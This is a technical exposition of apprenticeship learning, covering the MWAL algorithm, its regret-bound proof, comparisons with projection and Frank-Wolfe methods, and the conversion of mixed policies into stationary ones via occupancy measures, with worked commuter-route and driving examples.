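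Syed recommends that a designer who is unsure about only some of the signs negate only those features. He proves that the apprentice must then match the expert on the doubtful features and do at least as well on the others. A single doubtful feature is enough to reduce v* to zero, but how much real improvement it prevents depends on the environment.

Suppose the routes also differ in the share of each trip spent on a motorway, and nobody knows whether the commuter likes motorways. If the shares are 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.5 for C, the equal mixture of A and B matches the expert's 0.5 and keeps its advantage of 0.1 on safety and speed. If B's share is 0.6 instead, matching the expert requires three trips on B for every trip on A. Any such mixture is less safe than C, so the apprentice has to take C every day.

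The constant-zero feature also caps the game value at zero, even when all the signs are known. Every policy has a total of zero on it, so the adversary can put all the weight there and make every policy worth the same. Adding it to safety and speed in the route example would lower v* from 0.1 to 0, although the mixture would still beat the expert for any reward that gives safety or speed some weight. The same happens with any feature that no policy can influence, such as whether it is raining. A designer should leave such features out, since they add the same amount to every policy's value and so cannot affect which is better.

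### When a sign is wrong

Suppose the designer has given speed the wrong sign, and the true weights are w = (0, −1), perhaps because the commuter is afraid of fast roads and cares about nothing else. The mixture of A and B is then worth −0.6 per step and the expert's route −0.5, so the mixture does 0.1 worse than the expert instead of the expected 0.1 better. An apprentice that matched the expert would lose nothing.

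A wrong sign does less harm when other features also matter. If the true weights are (a, −b), with a and b positive, the mixture's margin over the expert is 0.1(a − b), so it still beats the expert as long as safety matters more than slowness. A feature with the wrong sign lowers the apprentice's margin over the expert by the size of its weight times the apprentice's margin on that feature. This loss can exceed v*, the gain guaranteed when the signs are right. When the expert takes D and the apprentice takes A, v* is 0, but if speed is bad and nothing else matters, the apprentice does 0.2 per step worse than the expert.

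Demonstrations from a competent expert can reveal such errors. Since v* is a lower bound on the expert's regret under the assumed signs, a large value means either that the expert is poor or that something is wrong with the features. In the route example, C is the best of the three routes only if both weights are negative (or, trivially, both zero). If a commuter with good judgment always takes C, the designer should suspect that both signs are wrong or that the list omits something like the toll. If the expert's skill is unknown, the demonstrations cannot show whether the problem is the expert or the features.

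### Features that are good only up to a point

Many natural features have no single correct sign. Going faster on an empty highway is good until it becomes dangerous, and a driver can keep too little or too much distance from the car in front. Negating a feature helps when more is always worse, but not when the best value lies in between.

Suppose the right speed is 50 and the expert always drives at 50. An apprentice that drives at 30 half the time and at 70 the other half has the same average speed, so it matches the expert on both speed and negated speed, but it never drives at the right speed. To prevent this, the designer has to change the feature.

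If going faster than 50 neither helps nor hurts, the designer can cap the feature at 50. If it hurts, the designer can use the negative squared distance from 50, because closer is always better. Shah and colleagues use costs of this kind for the cart and the lunar lander. A cart can be too far to the left or to the right, so the weight on its position has no fixed sign, but the weight on its squared distance from the center does.

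Both repairs require the designer to know the target. When the target t is unknown, expanding the square helps:

−(x − t)² = −x² + 2tx − t²

The last term is the same for every policy, so the designer can drop it. This leaves a weighted sum of −x², whose weight has a known sign, and x, whose weight depends on the target. With the features −x², x and −x, the apprentice must match the expert's average speed and must not exceed the expert's average squared speed. The driver who alternates between 30 and 70 fails the second requirement, with an average squared speed of 2,900 against the expert's 2,500. But the features now include both x and −x, so v* is 0.

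Shi and Knox suggest working out the objectives before choosing variables. The designer lists the objectives of the task and keeps asking why each one matters until the answers are basic. For instance, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimize time", which the designer can measure as the trip's duration in seconds. This procedure could resolve many doubtful signs. The sign of speed, for example, is doubtful because speed saves time but makes collisions more likely, whereas trip duration and collisions both have clear signs.

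The designer can face the same difficulty when choosing what to measure. For collisions, Shi and Knox propose peak acceleration or jerk, but a driver who brakes hard to avoid a crash scores badly on both. They warn that an agent may exploit such proxies, and they present the framework without testing it experimentally.

Splitting features also has a drawback, because each new feature gives the adversary another option and so can lower the game value but never raise it. A short list of broad features can guarantee larger gains, but the assumed signs of the weights are harder to believe.

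### The 2007 driving experiment

Syed and Schapire tested MWAL against Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm in the toy driving simulator, a three-lane highway with randomly generated traffic. They set three features by hand. The collision feature is 0 when the car touches another car and 1/2 otherwise. The off-road feature is 0 when it is on the grass and 1/2 otherwise. The speed feature is 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three possible speeds.

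The "fast" expert drives at top speed and doesn't care about collisions. The "bad" expert drives at the lowest speed and tries to hit cars and leave the road. The third test had no expert.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast expert** | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection algorithm | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Bad expert** | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
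| Projection algorithm | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| **No expert** | | | |
| MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm reproduced both experts, as guaranteed. It had no information about which features were good, so the comparison shows the value of knowing the signs more than the merits of one algorithm over the other. If MWAL had also been given negated copies of the three features, it too would have had to aim to match the expert. Syed and Schapire chose the features so that the signs were right, and they did not test what happens when a sign is wrong.

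The bad expert is the clearest case of a positive game value. MWAL's policy beats this expert on all three features, so it is better under every allowed reward. It gains 1/4 per step on speed. If the simulator counts at most one collision and one off-road per time step, 8.0 off-roads per second require at least eight steps per second, so the bad expert loses at most 0.14 per step on collisions and more than that on off-roads. Collisions leave the least room for improvement, and MWAL's policy achieves all of it by never touching another car. Its smallest margin over the expert therefore equals the upper limit on v*. Syed remarks that the policy effectively ignores the expert, and its results in the table match those of the policy learned with no expert.

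MWAL cut the fast expert's collisions by more than half, but here the game value does not account for the improvement. The fast expert always drives at top speed and never leaves the road, so no policy can do better on either feature, and v* = 0. A policy that copied the expert, collisions included, would also have been maximin.

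## Solving the game with multiplicative weights

MWAL found these policies without writing out the game matrix. The standard way to solve a matrix game is a linear program with a variable for every column, but this matrix has |A|^|S| columns (for |A| actions and |S| states), far too many for a computer to store.

Syed and Schapire instead adapted a method that Freund and Schapire had introduced in 1996 and published again in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). It plays the game over and over, and each round needs only two things:

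1. For given reward weights, a best response by the apprentice.
2. For a given policy, its payoff in each of the k rows.

Value iteration or a similar method finds the best response. The row payoffs come from the policy's feature expectations, which one can compute exactly by solving k systems of linear equations, one per feature, or approximate iteratively. The computation in both steps depends on the size of the MDP, not the number of policies.

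### MWAL line by line

The algorithm simulates both players and takes as input the MDP without its reward, the k features, the estimate μ̂_E of the expert's feature expectations, and the number of rounds T.

1. Set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), and set W(i) = 1 for each feature i.
2. Divide the numbers W(i) by their sum to get the trial weights w_t.
3. Find a policy π_t that is optimal for the reward w_t·φ(s).
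4. Compute its feature expectations μ(π_t).
5. Rescale its margin on each feature: x_t(i) = ((1 − γ)(μ_i(π_t) − μ̂_E,i) + 2)/4.
6. Multiply each W(i) by β raised to the power x_t(i), and return to line 2 until T rounds are complete.
7. Return the mixed policy that picks each of π₁, …, π_T with probability 1/T.

Since β is below 1, a feature on which π_t has a large margin loses more of its weight in line 6, so the adversary shifts weight toward the features on which the latest policy does worst relative to the expert. The algorithm uses the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, only in line 5. Line 3 doesn't need them, because w_t·μ_E is the same whichever policy the apprentice chooses.

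Line 5 rescales every margin to lie between 0 and 1, as the proof below requires. Features lie between −1 and 1, so a margin per step lies between −2 and 2. Line 5 therefore adds 2 and divides by 4, which turns a margin of zero into 1/2. Adding 2 has no effect on the weights, because it multiplies every W(i) by the same factor, which line 2 cancels. Dividing by 4 makes each update smaller.

### Two rounds on the commuter's routes

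The commuter whose expert always uses route C has two features to weigh, safety and speed. With T = 100, √(2 ln 2 / 100) is about 0.118 and β is about 0.895. In the first round the features have equal weight, and routes A and B tie at 0.6 per step. Suppose the planner breaks the tie in favor of A.

| Round | Weights (safety, speed) | Best response | Margins per step | Rescaled margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
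| 1 | (0.500, 0.500) | A | (0.4, −0.2) | (0.60, 0.45) |
| 2 | (0.496, 0.504) | B | (−0.2, 0.4) | (0.45, 0.60) |

After the first round, the algorithm multiplies the number for safety by 0.895^0.60 ≈ 0.935 and the number for speed by 0.895^0.45 ≈ 0.951. Speed now has slightly more than half the weight, which is enough to make B the best response. B's rescaled margins are the same as A's with the two features swapped, so the second update returns the weights to (0.5, 0.5), and the two rounds repeat. After 100 rounds the list contains A and B fifty times each, and choosing from it at random gives the maximin policy found earlier, which has a margin of 0.1 on both features.

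The other commuter, who takes A three days out of four and C on the fourth, is a better test because the maximin policy is asymmetric, choosing A with probability 7/8 and B with probability 1/8. A's margins over this expert are (0.1, −0.05) and B's are (−0.5, 0.55). A round of B therefore changes the logarithm of the ratio between the two weights by seven times as much as a round of A, in the opposite direction. The best response is A while safety has more than half the weight and B while it has less, so the algorithm settles into a cycle of seven rounds of A and one of B. This proportion does not have to be specified in advance. It arises because A needs seven rounds to reverse the change that one round of B makes to the weights.

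### Why the weights change gradually

A cruder adversary would put all its weight on whichever feature has the lowest total margin so far. On the routes with the expert on C, it might begin with safety. The apprentice answers with A and gains 0.4. Speed now has the lowest total, so the adversary switches to it, and the apprentice answers with B and gains another 0.4. The adversary keeps losing 0.4 per round in this way, although it would have lost only 0.1 per round on average against the same routes if it had stayed with either feature.

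The difference between those two figures, 0.3, is the adversary's average regret. Regret here compares the weights the adversary used with the best single weight vector it could have used against the same sequence of policies. Regan and Boutilier minimize a different kind of regret, which compares one policy with another. With a no-regret algorithm, the adversary's average regret shrinks toward zero as the game goes on, whatever the opponent does. The routes example shows that switching outright to the worst feature is not a no-regret algorithm. MWAL's adversary, by contrast, loses 0.1 in odd-numbered rounds and 0.1025 in even-numbered ones, so its average regret is about 0.001.

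In fictitious play, each player switches outright to the best response to the average of the other's past choices. Robinson proved that these averages converge to optimal strategies. Syed notes that this result doesn't bound the number of rounds needed, whereas the multiplicative rule has such a bound.

The rule is older than its use in games. Freund and Schapire built on the online prediction methods of Littlestone and Warmuth, and Arora, Hazan and Kale describe the same rule in several fields. One of their examples is AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers into an accurate one. When AdaBoost is viewed as a game, the rows are training examples, and the rule shifts weight toward the examples that the classifiers get wrong.

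### The regret bound

The proof follows the distance between the adversary's current weights w_t and any fixed weight vector p that it might have used instead. The measure of distance is relative entropy,

RE(p ‖ w) = Σᵢ p(i) ln( p(i)/w(i) )

which is zero when w = p and positive otherwise. The adversary's loss in round t is w_t·x_t, and p would have lost p·x_t.

**Step 1.** The update in lines 2 and 6 amounts to w_{t+1}(i) = w_t(i) β^{x_t(i)} / Z_t, where Z_t is the sum that makes the new weights add up to 1. Substituting this into the definition gives the change in distance over one round:

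RE(p ‖ w_{t+1}) − RE(p ‖ w_t) = ln(1/β) p·x_t + ln Z_t

**Step 2.** Because x_t(i) lies between 0 and 1, β^{x_t(i)} is at most 1 − (1 − β)x_t(i). This is where the rescaling matters. Averaging over the features gives Z_t ≤ 1 − (1 − β) w_t·x_t, and since ln(1 − y) ≤ −y, the change in distance is at most

ln(1/β) p·x_t − (1 − β) w_t·x_t

Whenever the adversary loses clearly more than p would have, this is negative, so its weights move closer to p.

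**Step 3.** Add up the changes over all T rounds. The intermediate distances cancel, leaving the final distance minus the initial one. The final distance is at least 0. The initial weights are equal, so the initial distance is at most ln k. Rearranging,

(1/T) Σₜ w_t·x_t ≤ [ln(1/β)/(1 − β)] (1/T) Σₜ p·x_t + ln k / (T(1 − β))

The adversary can do worse than p only to a limited extent, because each round in which it does worse reduces its distance from p, and that distance is at most ln k at the start.

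**Step 4.** Write a for √(2 ln k / T), so that β = 1/(1 + a). The factor ln(1/β)/(1 − β) is then at most 1 + a/2, and 1/(1 − β) equals 1 + 1/a. As the average loss of p is at most 1, the first factor adds at most a/2. The last term adds ln k/(Ta), which is also a/2, and ln k/T. The average regret is thus at most

Δ = √(2 ln k / T) + ln k / T

The formula for β balances two effects, each of which contributes a/2. A smaller β makes the adversary change its weights too much after each round, while a larger β makes it too slow to move away from its starting weights.

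### From low regret to a maximin policy

Let M be the matrix of rescaled margins, ṽ its game value, w̄ the average of the trial weights, and ψ̄ the mixed policy that MWAL returns. The following chain turns the regret bound into a guarantee for ψ̄:

ṽ = min_w max_ψ wMψ
 ≤ max_ψ w̄Mψ
 ≤ (1/T) Σₜ max_ψ w_tMψ
 = (1/T) Σₜ w_t·x_t
 ≤ min_w (1/T) Σₜ w·x_t + Δ
 = min_w wMψ̄ + Δ

The second line holds because w̄ is a weight vector the adversary could choose. In the third, the apprentice may pick a different policy for each w_t, which can only help it. The fourth holds because π_t is a best response to w_t, and the fifth applies the regret bound. The last holds because ψ̄ gives every π_t the same probability.

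The worst rescaled margin of ψ̄ is therefore within Δ of the best possible. Undoing the rescaling multiplies the error by 4/(1 − γ), so for every allowed reward

V(ψ̄) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − 4Δ/(1 − γ)

The chain also gives the simple proof of the minimax theorem that Freund and Schapire's paper is known for. The chain's first line is the value of the game when the adversary commits first, and its last line is at most the value when the apprentice commits first. The two values therefore differ by at most Δ, which goes to zero as T grows.

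Planning once for the averaged weights w̄ and discarding the list of policies can produce a policy that falls short of the expert, even though w̄ is nearly optimal for the adversary. On the routes, w̄ is close to (0.5, 0.5), and a planner given those weights could return A alone, which trails the expert by 0.2 on speed. Zahavy and colleagues, in their work on convex MDPs, prove that for some objectives there is no single reward whose optimal policies are the desired ones. In such cases, one has to average the policies.

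Syed and Schapire remark that at least one policy on MWAL's list must meet the guarantee by itself. This follows because the average value of the list meets it, and the best policy is no worse than the average. But which policy is best depends on the weights. With the expert on C, the best policy is A if only safety matters and B if only speed matters, so an apprentice that doesn't know the weights can't tell which one to keep.

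### Stopping early

For T = 100 and two features, Δ is 0.125, which is 0.5 per step in ordinary margins. The proof therefore guarantees only that the worst margin on the routes is at least 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. All three routes already meet this bound, since none trails the expert by more than 0.2 on any feature, so the guarantee is uninformative here even though the algorithm finds the exact answer.

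The quantities in the chain give a much sharper test while the algorithm is running. At any point,

(worst margin of the mixture so far) ≤ v* ≤ w_t·μ(π_t) − w_t·μ_E

for every round t already played. The left side is what the apprentice has secured. The right side is the most that any policy can gain under the weights w_t, and the adversary could have chosen those weights. With the expert on C, the first round gives an upper limit of 0.1 per step. After the second, the mixture's worst margin is also 0.1, so one can stop at two rounds and know that the result is optimal. When the planner is only approximate, the upper limit rises by the planner's possible error.

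### The full 2007 theorem

The chain assumes exact planning, exact feature expectations and an exact μ_E. Syed and Schapire's theorem allows for errors in all of these. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(ψ̄) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε

provided that the number of rounds T and the number of demonstrations m satisfy

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²)

m ≥ (2/(ε′(1 − γ))²) ln(2k/δ)

where ε′ is a third of what remains of ε after subtracting the other errors:

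ε′ ≤ [ ε − (2ε_F + ε_P + 2ε_H + 2ε_R/(1 − γ)) ] / 3

| Term | What it measures | Where it enters the proof |
|---|---|---|
| ε_P | How far π_t may fall short of optimal for w_t | In the best response |
| 2ε_F | Largest error in any feature expectation of π_t | Replacing true totals with estimates, and changing back |
| 2ε_H | Error from cutting off each demonstration after H steps | Replacing μ_E with μ̂_E, and changing back |
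| 2ε_R/(1 − γ) | Error from writing the reward as a weighted sum | Once for the apprentice's value and once for the expert's |

The planning and evaluation errors do not build up over the rounds because the proof averages them. The length H must be at least (1/(1 − γ)) ln(1/(ε_H(1 − γ))), which is 47 steps for γ = 0.9 and ε_H = 0.1.

One third of ε′ covers the adversary's regret. The other two thirds cover random error in μ̂_E, which enters twice for the same reason as the truncation error. The formula for m comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that the average of m independent bounded numbers is far from its mean. The formula has k inside the logarithm because the bound must hold for all k features at once. Neither T nor m depends on the number of states. Without demonstrations, there is no requirement on m and no truncation term.

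### What the theorem requires in numbers

Suppose there are ten features, all the errors in the table are zero, and the designer accepts a failure probability of δ = 0.05 and a shortfall of 0.1 per step, so ε(1 − γ) = 0.1. Then ε′(1 − γ) is 0.033, and the theorem requires about 9,300 rounds and 10,800 demonstrations.

The first figure is too low for the proof in Syed's thesis. When he converts the rescaled regret back into ordinary margins, he divides by 1 − γ but omits the factor of 4. With the factor restored, the same proof requires T to be 16 times as large, or about 149,000 rounds. The correction changes neither the growth with ln k nor the number of demonstrations.

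Small errors elsewhere increase these numbers. With γ = 0.9, the total permitted shortfall is ε = 1. If ε_P = 0.1, ε_F = 0.05, ε_H = 0.1 and ε_R = 0.01, the deductions add up to 0.6, leaving 0.4. Because T and m depend on the inverse square of the remainder, both grow by a factor of 6.25, and the theorem requires about 67,000 demonstrations. If ε_R were 0.05, the representation error alone would account for the entire permitted shortfall, and no number of rounds or demonstrations would satisfy the theorem.

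These are worst-case requirements. The regret bound has to hold against any sequence of policies, including one designed to mislead the adversary, while an actual planner returns the best policy for each w_t. Hoeffding's inequality likewise allows for an expert whose feature totals vary between extremes from run to run. The theorem is more useful for showing how T and m scale than for its constants. Halving the permitted error quadruples both, while squaring the number of features only doubles T.

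A mixture of 149,000 policies would be unwieldy and far larger than necessary. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020) note in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* that, by Carathéodory's theorem, k + 1 policies are enough to reproduce the feature expectations of any mixture, where k is the number of features. Ten features would need at most 11 policies.

### Rounds compared with the projection algorithm

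Each round of Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm involves the same two expensive tasks, planning for trial weights and evaluating the resulting policy. A comparison of the two algorithms therefore comes down to the number of rounds. Syed and Schapire give the projection algorithm's requirement as

T ≥ O( (k/(ε(1 − γ))²) ln( k/(ε(1 − γ)) ) )

where O(·) leaves out a constant factor. For a fixed error this grows as k ln k, against ln k for MWAL. Going from ten features to 1,000, with a normalized error of 0.1, multiplies the projection algorithm's bound by 200 and MWAL's by 3. MWAL also avoids the quadratic program that the projection algorithm solves at the end. Its bound on the number of demonstrations is lower by a factor of about k too, but Syed and Schapire credit this to their analysis and believe that it applies equally to the projection algorithm.

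Part of the gap in rounds came from a loose analysis of the older approach. In his thesis, Syed presents a matching method that he calls the Blackwell algorithm, after David Blackwell's theorem on repeated games with vector payoffs. In each round, the trial weights are the difference between μ_E and the average of the feature expectations so far, and at the end the algorithm mixes all the policies equally. It needs a number of rounds proportional to k, without the logarithmic factor. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues later removed that factor for the projection algorithm as well.

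The remaining difference, k versus ln k, comes from how each proof measures distance. The matching proofs use Euclidean distance, and the feature expectations lie in a k-dimensional cube whose diagonal grows as √k, so the squared distance grows as k. MWAL's proof starts from a relative entropy of at most ln k. The matching methods need more rounds, but their guarantee on Euclidean distance covers a wider set of reward weights than MWAL's guarantee does. If MWAL had to ensure a Euclidean distance of ε by making every coordinate accurate to ε/√k, it would need k times as many rounds and lose its advantage.

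Constants matter too when there are few features. With exact inputs, features between −1 and 1, and a permitted error of 0.1 per step, the two proofs in Syed's thesis give these requirements, once the missing factor of 4 is in place:

| Features | Blackwell algorithm | MWAL |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 7,600 |
| 100 | 40,000 | 15,100 |
| 1,000 | 400,000 | 22,700 |

MWAL has the better convergence guarantee when there are about 27 or more features. The driving simulator has only three, so MWAL's advantage there is its one-sided guarantee rather than faster convergence.

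### Pairing an online learner with a best response

In both algorithms, an online learner proposes reward weights based on earlier rounds, and a planner then best responds to them. Zahavy and colleagues' work on convex MDPs starts from the general result that, for such pairs, the averaged policy misses the optimum by at most the sum of the two players' average regrets. The planner has no positive regret because it chooses its best response after the current weights are set, so only the weight-setting learner's regret needs to be bounded. The apprentice can also be an online learner that improves its policy a little in each round, in which case its regret also enters the bound.

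| Method | Trial weights for the next round | Probabilities in the final mixture |
|---|---|---|
| MWAL | Multiplicative update of the current weights | Equal |
| Blackwell algorithm | μ_E minus the average so far | Equal |
| Projection algorithm | μ_E minus the current point | Set by a search along each line |
| Max-margin algorithm | μ_E minus the nearest point that the listed policies can reach | Those of the nearest mixture |

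MWAL's rule is a special case of online mirror descent, a family of methods that limit how far each update can move. The projection algorithm is in the same class as "follow the leader", which in every round plays whatever would have been best against the past rounds. Follow the leader did badly in the route example, where the adversary jumped from one feature to the other. It does well in matching because the best weights are the direction from the current mixture to the expert, which changes only a little when the mixture changes.

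Follow the leader paired with a best response is the same procedure as the Frank-Wolfe method, a 1956 algorithm for minimizing a convex function over a convex set. Frank-Wolfe approximates the function linearly at the current point, finds the point in the set that minimizes this approximation, and moves part of the way toward it. In apprenticeship learning, the set contains the feature expectations of all mixed policies, and the function is half the squared distance to μ_E. Its gradient at x is x − μ_E, so minimizing the linear approximation means finding an optimal policy for the weights μ_E − x. Moving to the point closest to μ_E on the line between x and that policy's feature expectations completes one round of the projection algorithm. Zahavy and colleagues point out that the name "projection algorithm" is ironic, since much of Frank-Wolfe's appeal is that it avoids projections onto the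 set.

This equivalence lets apprenticeship learning use improvements from optimization. The projection algorithm can reduce the weight of a poor policy from an early round only by adding better ones. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues add "away steps", which move directly away from such a policy and can remove it from the list. The squared distance to the expert then shrinks by at least a constant factor e^(−ρ) per round, so the number of rounds grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². They tested the method on a five-by-five grid and a simulated highway with two cars, averaging ten runs of each algorithm. Away steps brought the apprentice closer to the expert's feature expectations in both, though the experiments did not include MWAL.

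The guaranteed constant-factor reduction can be very small. The rate is ρ = (1 − γ)²C²/(8k), where C is the smallest gap between a face of the set and the vertices outside that face. With ten features, γ = 0.9 and C = 1, the bound guarantees a tenfold reduction in squared distance only about every 18,000 rounds. C could be much smaller in a set with so many vertices, and the paper leaves open how to bound it using properties of the MDP.

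Published accounts also conflict on whether the max-margin algorithm is faster than the projection algorithm. The paper on convex MDPs identifies the max-margin algorithm with a variant of Frank-Wolfe that finds the best mixture of all listed policies in every round, and concludes that it has a better convergence rate than the projection algorithm, "as was observed empirically" by Abbeel and Ng. But Syed and Schapire report that the projection algorithm was slightly faster in the same experiments.

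Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues contend that methods based on no-regret learning, including MWAL, cannot improve on 1/ε² rounds. This limits what the general regret bound can prove, but MWAL can still finish sooner in a particular game, as it did on the routes. The speed proved for away steps does not carry over to the game with known signs. The proof relies on the squared distance being strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at no less than some fixed rate in every direction. The worst margin over the expert is the lowest of k linear functions, which has flat pieces and sharp corners, so the proof does not apply to it.

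## Occupancy measures and turning a mixed policy into a stationary one

MWAL and the projection algorithm both return a mixed policy, which draws one policy at random at the start of each run. Syed calls this draw a "lottery", and the guarantee holds only on average over it. A mixture of 100 driving policies could beat the expert by 0.1 per step on average even if 99 of them do better than the expert by 0.11 and the last does worse by 0.89. If the draw picks the last one, the car follows it for the whole run.

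The apprentice can't tell by itself which policy on the list meets the guarantee, but Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer test the policies by hand and pick an acceptable one. Because k + 1 policies are always enough for a task with k features, the designer needs to examine at most four for the driving simulator, but up to 101 for a task with 100 features.

Syed and colleagues instead replace the list with a single stationary policy that has the same value. They describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there.

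### Counting discounted visits

The occupancy measure of a policy π has one entry for every state-action pair,

x(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a) ]

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each entry is the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The entries add up to 1/(1 − γ). They are the feature expectations one would get by giving every state-action pair its own feature.

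The value of the policy and its ordinary feature expectations are then weighted sums:

V(π) = Σ_{s,a} R(s, a) x(s, a)  and  μ_i(π) = Σ_{s,a} φ_i(s, a) x(s, a)

Rewards and features here may depend on the action as well as the state. Both formulas are linear in x, but value need not be linear in the action probabilities, because changing what the agent does in an early state also changes how often it reaches later ones. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) points out this nonlinearity before using occupancy measures to merge policies in games with several agents.

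An arbitrary list of nonnegative numbers need not be an occupancy measure, because the visits have to be consistent with the environment's transitions. The flow constraints express this requirement:

Σₐ x(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′, a′) θ(s′, a′, s) for every state s

x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a

Here α(s) is the probability that a run starts in s. The left side counts visits to s, since the agent takes exactly one action per visit. The right side counts the same visits by how the agent got there. Either the run starts in s, or the agent arrives from some pair (s′, a′) one step later, in which case the visit is multiplied by γ.

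The constraints are linear, so the points that satisfy them form a convex polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. The 128 by 128 grid with four moves has 16,384 equations in 65,536 unknowns, which is large but manageable, unlike the game matrix for the same grid.

### Recovering the policy from its visits

Syed and colleagues prove that the points satisfying the flow constraints are exactly the occupancy measures of stationary policies. The policy belonging to a point x is

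π(a|s) = x(s, a) / Σ_{a′} x(s, a′)

which is the share of the visits to s on which the agent takes action a.

The proof starts from a fixed stationary policy π and divides each flow constraint among the actions:

x(s, a) = π(a|s) [ α(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′, a′) θ(s′, a′, s) ]

The occupancy measure of π satisfies these equations because every visit to s either occurs at the first step of the run or comes one step after a visit to some state-action pair.

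It remains to show that nothing else satisfies these equations. There are as many equations as unknowns, so they can be written as Ax = b, where A is a square matrix equal to the identity minus γ times the probabilities of moving from one pair to the next. The probabilities of moving from any pair (s′, a′) sum to 1, so the terms subtracted in that pair's column sum to γ. Since γ is below 1, the column's diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of its other entries. A matrix with this property in every column is called strictly diagonally dominant and is invertible, so the equations have only one solution. Alternatively, the difference between any two solutions equals γ times itself after one more transition. A transition can't increase the sum of the absolute values, so the difference must be zero.

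Any x that satisfies the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of the policy π defined by the ratio above. The ratio's denominator equals the right side of the flow constraint for s, so x satisfies the divided equations for this π. The occupancy measure of π is the only solution to those equations.

The ratio is undefined in a state with no visits. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, note that the choice of action there doesn't matter, because the agent almost surely never reaches it. This is true within the model, but if a real car could end up in a state that is never reached in the model, the designer would still have to specify what the car does there.

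### Averaging visits instead of action probabilities

Suppose a mixed policy draws π_j with probability λ_j, and x_j is the occupancy measure of π_j. The expected visits of the mixture are the average x̄ = Σ_j λ_j x_j. Each x_j satisfies the flow constraints, which are linear, and the probabilities λ_j sum to 1, so x̄ satisfies them too. By the theorem, x̄ is the occupancy measure of the stationary policy

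π̄(a|s) = Σ_j λ_j x_j(s, a) / Σ_{a′} Σ_j λ_j x_j(s, a′)

In each state, π̄ averages the action probabilities of the listed policies, weighting each policy π_j in proportion to λ_j times its discounted number of visits to that state.

For example, let γ = 0.5 and suppose an agent starts at home, where it can stay or leave. If it leaves, it enters an absorbing state and remains there forever. A policy that always stays makes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 discounted visits to "home, stay". A policy that leaves at once makes one visit to "home, leave" and 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 discounted visit to the absorbing state.

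| Policy | Home, stay | Home, leave | Absorbing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave at once | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Even mixture of the two | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stationary, stay with probability 2/3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stationary, stay with probability 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The even mixture makes 1.5 visits to home and stays on 1 of them, so the equivalent stationary policy stays with probability 1/1.5 = 2/3. This is above 1/2 because the policy that stays visits home twice as often as the policy that leaves. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities would give 1/2 and the wrong occupancies. If staying had a reward of 1 and everything else 0, the averaged policy would earn 2/3, while the mixture would earn 1.

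The error can be much larger. Suppose a corridor has exits ten cells to the left and ten cells to the right of the starting cell, and the mixed policy picks "always go left" or "always go right" with equal probability at the start. The agent then exits in ten steps. If we average the action probabilities directly, the agent moves left or right at random in every cell and takes 100 steps on average. The correct conversion also picks a direction at random in the starting cell, but only "always go right" visits the cells to the right, so the converted policy always goes right there. It likewise always goes left in the cells to the left, so the agent exits in ten steps.

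### Other policies with a stationary equivalent

Mixed policies are one case of a more general result. Laroche and colleagues prove that every policy whose choices depend on the history of the current run has a stationary counterpart with the same occupancy measure. They say that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally proved this before. However, *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) already gives the discounted version for very general state spaces, citing Feinberg and Rothblum (2012). Laroche and colleagues' proof also covers some undiscounted problems.

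The short 2008 proof that v* is never negative assumed a stationary expert. The general result extends it to non-stationary experts, such as the driver who stays cautious after a near miss. Some stationary policy has the same feature totals as this driver, so the apprentice can match this expert too.

An expert whose policy changes from one run to the next has no single occupancy measure. Laroche and colleagues treat the recorded runs as a mixture that draws one of the successive policies with equal probability. A single stationary policy then reproduces the mixture's average visits. The same reasoning applies to recordings pooled from several drivers.

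*Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) goes in the opposite direction, turning a randomized policy into a mixture of deterministic ones. It does this for episodes with a fixed number of steps by drawing the actions for every state and step in advance. This works because each combination of state and step comes up at most once per episode. It would fail for a stationary policy that returns to the same state. Drawing "stay" in advance with probability 2/3 and keeping that choice on every visit gives 4/3 visits to "home, stay" instead of 1.

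A suitable mixture still exists, but its probabilities are different (1/2 in the example). *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that, for a class of models in which runs eventually end, mixing d + 1 deterministic stationary policies is enough to match any policy's d expected totals. Discounting fits this description because it affects expected totals in the same way as ending the run with probability 1 − γ after each step. Syed and Schapire's apprentice, who mixes deterministic policies, can therefore reach the same feature expectations as the 2008 apprentice, who chooses among all stationary policies, and the game value is the same for both.

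### What the conversion preserves

The stationary policy and the mixture have the same occupancy measure x, so they have the same expected value for every reward on state-action pairs, including rewards that depend on features the designer never listed. The conversion does not require knowing the reward weights.

The guarantee still holds only on average. For the commuter who mixes routes A and B equally, the equivalent stationary policy chooses a route at random at the fork and stays on it, just as the mixture does. The conversion therefore gives the apprentice a shorter description of what to do but doesn't prevent the bad days.

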